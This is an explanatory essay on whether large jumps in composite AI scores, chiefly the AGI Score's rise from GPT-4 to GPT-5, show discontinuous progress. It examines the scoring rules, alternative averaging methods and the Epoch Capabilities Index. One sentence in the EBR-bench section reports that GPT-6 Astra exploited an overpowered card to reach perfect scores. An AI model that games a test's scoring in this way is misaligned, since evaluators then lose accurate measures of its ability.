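# Whether Large Jumps in Composite AI Benchmark Scores Show Discontinuous Progress

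## What counts as a jump, and what counts as discontinuous progress

A composite score combines an AI system's results on many tests into one number. Researchers use these scores to track how fast AI is improving, and occasionally one jumps. The best-known jump is in the AGI Score, a percentage scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on which 100% stands for the mental breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and its successor, GPT-5 (2025), at 57%, and calls this "rapid progress". The two scores alone don't show that progress was discontinuous, meaning that AI broke with its earlier course instead of continuing along it. Whether any other evidence shows this depends largely on how "discontinuous" is defined.

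Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates GPT-4 to 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 to 7 August 2025. The AGI Score rose from 27% to 57% between those two models, which is 30 points in almost 29 months, or about 12.5 points a year. This is an average between two measured models, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no others on their website for the score. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, nine models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's own composite score, but none of them has a published AGI Score. The rise from 27% to 57% may look sudden partly because these scores are missing. GPT-5 is also no longer recent. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood 12 points above it on the ECI, about half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on that index.

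### Benchmarks, composite scores and cognitive batteries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, it might contain several hundred mathematics problems and score a model by the share it solves. One benchmark covers a narrow range of skill, so once models approach full marks it is saturated and can no longer measure further improvement. When Epoch AI compared three generations of OpenAI's models, it found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had managed more than a trivial score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Composite scores exist partly to get around this problem by pooling many tests, some easy and some hard.

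Psychologists have pooled tests for much longer, in cognitive batteries that cover separate mental abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. The AGI Score adapts these batteries to machines and adds up the results from ten equally weighted domains. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed list of questions, and people grade the systems by hand, so different graders may arrive at different totals.

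### How developers train and run a model

The systems being tested are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable settings called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages.

Pretraining is the stage that uses the most data. The developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples (for a language model, mostly text in which it has to predict what comes next), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and for most of the past decade developers improved their models mainly by increasing it.

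The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the algorithm raises the probability of rewarded outputs and lowers that of penalized ones. The reward can reflect what human judges prefer or, in mathematics and programming, can come from an automatic check of the answer, which is easy to repeat.

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. An ordinary model begins its answer at once, but a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, so it uses more compute per question during inference (running the finished model). OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after GPT-4 and before GPT-5. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra compute during inference, although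 larger pretraining runs still help.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls AI progress discontinuous may be making any of three claims. The first is that progress made a level jump, rising once above the earlier trend line and then continuing at its old pace. The second is that the slope changed, so that yearly gains were larger after some date than before it, without a jump. The third is that a new kind of mechanism began to produce the gains, which is a claim about causes rather than the shape of the curve.

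People often run these together, and it is easy to see why, since a new mechanism might well bring both a jump and a faster pace. But each can hold without the others. Take three invented histories of a score that gains 4 points a year until year 4:

| What happens after year 4 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump: one exceptionally large increase in training compute, same method | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
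| Change of slope: compute grows faster every year, same method | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 | 50 |
| New mechanism: a different training method takes over, same pace | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 38 |

In the top row, the score jumps 16 points in one year and then goes back to gaining 4 a year. In the middle row, no single year stands out much, but the yearly gain rises permanently from 4 points to 7. The bottom row is a straight line, so the scores alone don't show that developers replaced their method, perhaps because the old one was nearing its limit. The top two rows both begin at 10 and end at 50, so someone who measured only the models of years 1 and 8 couldn't distinguish them from each other or from a steady climb of 5.7 points a year.

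Statisticians in public health have long faced the same problem, when they ask whether a law or a vaccine altered the course of a disease. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation. With one adjustment, so that the last term counts time from the break, it reads:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·(T − T0)·X

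Y is the outcome, T is time, T0 is the date of the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The slope of the earlier trend is b1, the jump in level is b2, and the change in slope is b3. With the break at year 4, the top row of the table has b2 = 12 and b3 = 0, the middle row has b2 = 0 and b3 = 3, and the bottom row has zero for both. No term represents the mechanism, so curve fitting alone cannot establish that the mechanism changed.

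Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect in January 2005. Using 59 months of data, they estimated an 11% drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events. They had assumed a level change before fitting the model, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly. They advise analysts to choose the type of change in advance, since choosing whichever shape fits the data makes them more likely to mistake random fluctuation for an effect. In discussions of AI scores, people tend to see a striking number first and then look for a sense of "discontinuous" that fits it.

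In the history of technology, jumps in level, changes in the rate of progress and changes of mechanism have sometimes occurred separately. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI will advance abruptly, covers 38 trends, most of them chosen because a break seemed likely. The Washington Monument of 1884 raised the record for the tallest structure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, though its builders worked in stone, as cathedral builders had. The neural network AlexNet turned image recognition towards deep learning in 2012, one of the field's clearest changes of mechanism, yet its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of competition results. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, but with no jump in level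 of more than ten years when measured against a single line through all the records. Superconductors had both a jump in level and a change in rate. A material of 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

How new a mechanism must be to count as discontinuous is harder to settle than the size of a jump. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) roughly grades advances as business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models, or "paradigm shifts" on the scale of pretrained transformers, the network design behind today's language models. By this grading, the change between GPT-4 and GPT-5 included a breakthrough but no paradigm shift. Two people could therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether the change was discontinuous, because one counts breakthroughs and the other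 counts only paradigm shifts.

### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a level jump is usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, because 16 raw points may be a lot on one scale and very little on another. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, the result is zero if nothing improves for a century and the whole century's expected progress then arrives at once.

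AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and towers better than AI, where jumps are better measured in months because the trends are only a few years old. Epoch AI puts the pace of the best non-reasoning models at 6 ECI points a year. Ten years of progress at that pace would be 60 points, but GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are only 36 points apart.

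The answer also depends heavily on which earlier rate one uses. Suppose a model appears three months after the last record and beats it by 6 points. It is nine months early if the earlier rate was 6 points a year, but only about two months early if the rate was 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the best reasoning models. The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. AI Impacts examined the record tonnage of Royal Navy ships of the line between 1637 and 1876. It finds eleven discontinuities of at least ten years if it assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if it assumes hyperbolic growth, which accelerates faster than exponential growth. For this reason, it reserves the label "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, and it generally waits for the third data point before starting a new trend line when growth appears to have entered a faster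 phase.

This measure gives no size for the rise from 27% to 57%. AI Impacts does not assess a data point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no prior trend to compare it with, and GPT-5 has only one predecessor on the AGI Score. The figure of 12.5 points a year cannot serve as the prior trend, since it was calculated from the same rise. Showing a jump would require a score for at least one model older than GPT-4, and preferably several, plus scores for the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

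### From a score to a cause

Concluding that AI development entered a new phase because a score rose by 30 points requires three inferences, from score to ability, from ability to trend, and from trend to cause. If any of these is weak, the jump in the score is poor evidence about whether progress was smooth or discontinuous.

Inferring a gain in general ability from a 30-point rise in score requires assuming that the two correspond in size, and there are reasons to be careful about this. Khoja and Hiscott, the former a co-author of the AGI Score, name GPT-5's main improvements as image support, audio support, mathematical skill and a much larger context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at once. A model that accepts no sound gets no points on tests of hearing, however well it reasons, and can gain points as soon as its developer connects an audio input. The system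 can then do more, but this may not be the same kind of gain as better reasoning, and the total doesn't distinguish between them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading" because a system might reach 90% while scoring zero on storing new memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Test results also tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

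Inferring a trend from a measurement of ability requires more measurements, made in the same way on models from before and after the supposed break. The AGI Score lacks these, so most of the evidence on whether AI progress has jumped or sped up comes from composite indices that have them, such as the ECI.

Strong evidence that a break occurred does not establish what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that on three of four measures, a separate line for reasoning models fits best, with both a one-off jump and a pace two to three times as fast. But larger-scale reinforcement learning, more compute at inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the date of the break cannot identify which of them caused it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues treat such coinciding events as one of the main threats to causal inference from a time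 series. Their remedies include using a comparison group that the change did not reach and, where possible, withdrawing the change to see whether the effect goes away. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to test one pretrained model with and without the later training, or with more and less time to reason.

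## How a test battery borrowed from human psychology gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%

The AGI Score takes its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model of human mental abilities behind almost all major IQ tests. The theory is based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with closer links between similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests. Psychologists group tests into abilities using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities to account for many correlations. CHC theory arranges the results of a century of this work in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and more than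 80 narrow ones, following the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-authored the AGI Score.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept only part of this scheme. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure cognitive rather than physical abilities. They combined general and specialist knowledge into one domain, and they split the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into two, although older versions of the theory treat them as a single ability. They gave every domain the same 10% weight because they don't know which abilities matter most. In people, reasoning tests predict results on other tests well, which might be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the same correlation holds for AI systems.

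*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws a useful line here. CHC theory predates the argument about AGI, so nobody can accuse its makers of picking domains that flatter a particular model. The choice of tests and weights came later, and Hendrycks and colleagues made it specifically for AI. The theory's standing among psychologists therefore lends support to the list of domains, but much less to the figures of 27% and 57%. (Whether categories found in people suit machines at all is a separate question.)

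### How a system earns points

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a few whole percentage points. A grader decides whether the system is proficient at each ability, using example tasks and, where a suitable benchmark exists, a pass mark. For some abilities, passing the benchmark is only a minimum requirement. For others, it is enough "subject to memorization and robustness checks", which means the grader should first make sure the model didn't learn the questions during training.

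The rules for giving credit differ a good deal from one ability to the next:

| Ability | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top marks in US Advanced Placement exams: 1 point for one subject, 2 for two or more |
| Algebra | 2 | 1 point for school-exam problems and 1 for competition problems; over 90% on the algebra part of the MATH benchmark is enough for both |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, a classic IQ test of completing patterns, once in words and once in pictures; each version gives 1 point from the human median and 2 from the 90th percentile |
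| Visual perception | 4 | 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks, 4 only for all five |
| Speech recognition | 4 | 2 points for a human-level error rate on clean recordings, 2 more for noisy ones |
| Avoiding invented facts | 4 | An error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Recalling faces, stories, procedures and the like in a new session, in most tasks after 48 hours' worth of other experience |

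Most of these rules award points in steps, so a model gains nothing by moving from the 51st to the 89th percentile on Raven's matrices, or by cutting its rate of invented answers from 40% to 6%. Points are also capped. A model can't earn more than 2 points for algebra, however far it goes beyond school competitions. In the speed domain, a model has to match the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends reasoning before a simple answer counts against it. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning.

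### Where the 30 points come from

Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores for every narrow ability, so it is possible to trace the whole gain:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 | Deduction 2, induction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 | Geometry 2, calculus 2, algebra 1, probability 1 |
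| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 | Speech recognition 4, synthetic voice 2 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 | English usage 2, letters 1, reading comprehension 1 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 | Perception 2, generating images and video 2 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 | Visual 1, cross-modal 1 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 | Culture 1 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
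| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 | |

GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains, and three of those four (reasoning, hearing and vision) account for 17 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. When the domains are broken down into narrow abilities, those on which GPT-4 scored zero account for 25 of the points, and improvements on partial credit account for only 5.

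However, some of these zeros reflect inputs and outputs that GPT-4 lacked. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not take in or produce images or audio. Vision and hearing account for 10 points of the gain. Another 2 points come from working memory tasks that involve remembering pictures and linking information across senses. Together, these 12 points make up 40% of the jump. If the graders had used a version that handled images or audio, the starting score would probably have been higher and the jump smaller.

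Speech recognition is the largest single entry, at 4 points, which equals the entire gain in reading and writing. The ability is not new to AI, and LibriSpeech, the benchmark that sets the pass mark, dates from 2015. The gain probably reflects when OpenAI connected speech to its main chatbot more than when computers became good at transcribing it.

GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning even though it could attempt the tests, many of which are written in words. It fell short of the pass marks for deduction, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) and planning, and it scored below the human median on Raven's matrices. Reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge together added another 18 points to GPT-5's score. Missing inputs may explain a little of that gain, because half of the induction test uses pictures, a few of the geometry examples come with a diagram,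 and the knowledge point is for culture, where graders may allow web search or use pictures and music. Even a strict count leaves a large gain on text alone, mainly in reasoning and mathematics.

GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 in the last three domains even though its scores there are no higher. Both models lost all 4 points for invented facts, and the score would be the same whether GPT-5 invented slightly fewer than GPT-4 or far fewer. In the speed domain, both models already beat people at reading, writing and arithmetic but failed the other seven tests, where GPT-5 could handle images and sound, but only slowly. The scoring also left no room for a gain in text-based working memory, where GPT-4 already had full marks. GPT-5's much better handling of long documents earned a point under reading comprehension instead.

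### The jump under other rules

Because the total adds up scores from ten domains, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A model with full marks in mathematics and none in memory gets the same total as one with half marks in both. Fourati (2025) objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, pointing out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the rest, that poor working memory holds back reasoning and learning, and that the weakest component often limits a complex machine. In his view, a system should be called general only if it is adequate in every domain.

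His measure replaces the ordinary average with a whole family of averages. If s1 to s10 are the domain scores as fractions of full marks, then

M(p) = [(s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (for ten domains, the tenth root of their product), and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter again. Take a system with only two domains, at 90% and 10%. The ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. He calculates M(p) all the way from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

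Coherence score = ½ × the area under M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1

GPT-4 comes out at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. (Fourati started from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, which makes little difference.)

Both models score zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes the product zero, so the geometric mean is strictly 0% for both and shows no jump. To keep the formula usable, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. Because the tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, this raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. The table below applies several rules to the published domain scores, except in the row for Fourati's measure, which gives his own figures.

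| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten domains (the AGI Score) | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Average without vision and hearing | 34% | 59% | 25 |
| Average with both long-term memory domains merged into one | 28% | 61% | 33 |
| Fourati's coherence score | 7% | 24% | 17 |
| The same, with zeros replaced by 1% | 12% | 36% | 24 |
| Geometric mean, with zeros left as zeros | 0% | 0% | 0 |
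| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Leaving out vision and hearing shrinks the jump by only 5 points, because the remaining eight domains then count for more. Unequal weights could produce any gain between 0 and 70 points, because GPT-5 rose from 0% to 70% of the marks available for reasoning and not at all in three other domains. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many possible.

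Whether the stricter measure is better depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues are close to Fourati here, comparing intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. But they also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to cover for a missing ability. A model with no lasting memory can reread an entire codebase each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, and believe that rereading fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Still, the workarounds succeed often enough that a system scoring zero on memory storage keeps some overall ability, whereas the geometric mean would score the whole system at zero. The right rule probably lies somewhere between the two, and averaging over a range of p is a sensible way to handle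 not knowing where, although using −1 to 1 as the range is also a choice.

As further support, Fourati compares his scores with results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to the ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to his 7%. This evidence is thin because it uses only one benchmark per model, a different one each time, and an easier benchmark would have made the ordinary average look like the better match.

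The coherence score can jump further than the AGI Score, though it may appear to be the more cautious measure. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a modest improvement in one domain, memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. The AGI Score would rise by 3 points. Under his formula, the model's score would rise from 24% to about 55%, a jump as large as the AGI Score's rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

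### Later models and the missing memory

No AGI Score has appeared for a 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. In a note on the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja gives a 50% chance that some system will reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Later gains would have to come from different domains than the earlier ones. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a successor that was much better at either would score no higher there. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, memory storage accounts for 10 and speed for 7. Retrieval, vision and working memory account for 6 each, hearing for 4, reasoning for 3 and knowledge for 1. Memory storage is also the only domain in which both models scored zero, and the best recent evidence about it comes from a board game.

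EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at an unfamiliar task through practice. The model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure wilderness card game, and may keep notes between attempts. A player can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models beat GPT-5 only because they started from a higher level. They also explored few of the available decks, even though most of the attempts were purely for practice. A strategy guide by an experienced player, which Epoch AI compares to an answer key, added 2 to 3.5 objectives.

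This finding is already partly out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a revised method that compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score in a separate run without practice. In July the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, practice added 5 objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and 2 to 3 to the scores of other leading models. After GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models also began to outscore, on average, the median of 13 people who had played under similar conditions. Part of Astra's success came from one overpowered card, which it exploited to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. The best human player had found the same trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card.

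Even the newer results can't be converted directly into points for memory storage. Generality Labs, an outside auditor hired by Epoch AI, concluded that a model can carry lessons from one game to the next only through its notes and the summaries that replace older text when its context window fills up. Its weights stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues require testing in a new session and forbid external tools such as web search. They suggest that a true long-term memory might continually adjust a model's weights, but don't say whether a file of notes would count. A lenient grader could probably award a 2026 model several points for recalling a phone number or the plot of a story from its notes, but a strict one would still give zero.

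How much a model learns also depends on the feedback it gets. In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which range from scientific discovery to software engineering, and receive detailed feedback as they work. Agents' learning speed on these tasks has roughly doubled every three months across model generations. However, this is learning within one long task, while the AGI Score measures whether a model retains anything in a later session.

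### Tests that compare AI with people directly

An IQ score shows how someone ranks among other people, not what share of tasks they completed. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so someone at the 90th percentile has an IQ of about 119. The AGI Score uses such a ranking only for Raven's matrices, and it reduces the result to 0, 1 or 2 points. On either the picture or the verbal version, an AI system could go from an IQ of 101 to 118 without changing its total.

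ARC-AGI-3 also scores AI systems against human performance, though it isn't an IQ test. The system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with a human. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, human testers solved every environment at the first attempt, while the best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. The scoring rule squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A system could therefore solve a fair number of levels and still score below 1% if it used far more actions than a person would.

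ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra, the next model, scored 62.7%, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, which also reports a nearly perfect result with a custom set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts that result at 99.9%. The same model's score can thus vary by almost 40 points depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a set-up in which the model could write and run its own code, and finds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

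A rise from 0.43% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is much larger than the rise from 27% to 57% on the AGI Score, but it would barely change the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues link ARC-AGI-3 to what they call adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, and full marks would have added one point to its total.

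## How indices combine many benchmarks into one number

An index that reuses benchmark results can cover far more models than the AGI Score, which relies on people to grade each system by hand. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits a statistical model to scores from about 40 benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, is a weighted average of scores from about ten. The choice of method can determine whether a new model looks like an advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI but only tied its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis index.

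### From benchmark scores to a capability estimate

The ECI's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Besides saturation at the top of a benchmark's scale, the paper describes the same problem at the bottom, where very weak models all score about zero, or about 25% if they can guess among four options. Ho and colleagues therefore join benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale.

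They do this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a discrimination, α, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls the slope. The formula connecting them is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability is 2 below the benchmark's difficulty should score 12%, one whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one 2 above it should score 88%.

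Discrimination controls how quickly the score climbs through the middle of the curve. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their curves are very different:

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
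| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The mix of questions is one reason for such differences. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and nearly useless elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but few questions apply at any one level, so the results are noisier. ARC-AGI is more like the first kind of test and WeirdML more like the second.

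### Comparing models that never took the same test

Few benchmarks are useful for both old and new models, so the ECI depends on models in between that have taken both the older and the newer tests. To see how this works, it helps to turn the formula around. If s is a model's score as a fraction, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

When two models have taken the same benchmark, subtracting one equation from the other removes D, which leaves the difference between their capabilities. Here is an invented example with α = 1 for both tests:

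| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

The easy test puts the middle model 2 units above the old one, and the hard test puts the new model 2 units above the middle one. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old model, even though they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are about 2% for the old model on the hard test and about 98% for the new model on the easy one.

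In practice, nobody knows the discriminations in advance either, and every score contains some error. Ho and colleagues estimated roughly 280 unknown quantities together, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Models with many results connect the benchmarks in several ways, so the scale doesn't usually depend on a single link as it does in the example.

A bad link can still distort the scale. Suppose the developer of the middle model had trained it specifically for the easy test, so that it scored 95% instead of 88%. The middle model would then appear almost 3 units above the old one, and the new model almost 5 units above the old one, even though the new model's own result was sound. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only favourable results. To limit selective publication, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from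 independent leaderboards, which publish unfavourable results too.

A model also needs enough informative results to get an ECI score. Under the current rules, at least four of its benchmark scores must fall between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, the fit uses all its benchmark scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

### Fixing the scale with two anchor models

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores the same. Doubling them all and halving every α would make no difference either. The data therefore determine neither where the scale starts nor how large a unit is. Epoch AI settles both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale originally set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. If c is a model's capability on the original, raw scale,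 then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

A model halfway between the two anchors gets 140, and one as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 170. (Whether these equal distances stand for equal gains in ability is another matter.)

The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but tying them to two models makes every other score depend on the raw gap between those models. If new results widened that gap by 10% and nothing else changed, a model 20 points above GPT-5 would drop to about 18 points above it. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. An ECI score therefore needs a date, and a comparison between two models should use scores from the same fit.

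### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for estimating the index, which Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method produces a probability distribution for each unknown quantity instead of only a best estimate. A model's published score is the average of its distribution. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions of the fit are right. The two anchors have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

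The fit starts from wide, flat distributions for capability and difficulty and uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute. Because it doesn't assume that a model released in September should be close in capability to one released in August, it neither smooths out jumps over time nor favours them.

The Bayesian method also allows for the fact that some benchmarks give noisier results than others. If μ is the expected score and σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%, then

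standard deviation of the score = 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

Scores near 0% or 100% therefore vary less than scores in the middle. But they also say less about capability, because the curve is so flat there. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives a rough idea of how well one score pins down a model. Take a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with noise of 10 percentage points in the middle. A score of 50% locates the model to within about 2 ECI points, a score of 90% to within about 3, and a score of 99% only to within about 10. (These are standard deviations, so the true value will quite often lie further away.)

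Perfect scores cause a more specific problem because the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses for benchmark results, can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. The method therefore changes 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the results depend on this choice. They might, because on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula matches an expected score of 99% to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% to one 33 points above, and 99.99% to one 44 points above. A model's other scores limit how much a perfect score can raise its estimate, but the models with the most perfect scores are often the ones setting records.

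Epoch AI can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Álvarez and Barry give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. To calculate such a figure, the software draws thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the benchmark results (4,000 in a standard run) and counts how often the first model is more capable. Comparing the two models' intervals is less reliable because part of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of benchmarks that both models took. This moves both scores up or down together, so the intervals may overlap a lot even when the order is fairly certain.

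A probability of 72% is a modest lead, since two equally matched models would get 50%. It doesn't mean that Astra does better on 72% of tasks. The figure depends on the assumptions that one number can describe a model's ability and that nobody trained either model to do well on the benchmarks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The revision changed the leading models' scores very little. The order of the top two was already unclear, since *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had put Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in joint first place.

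### An average of changing tests

The Artificial Analysis index is much simpler to calculate than the ECI, which combines results that different organisations obtained in different ways. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. If a model scores 50 on a test weighted 60% and 80 on a test weighted 40%, its index is 62. Anyone with the test results can check the sum and see which tests produced a gain.

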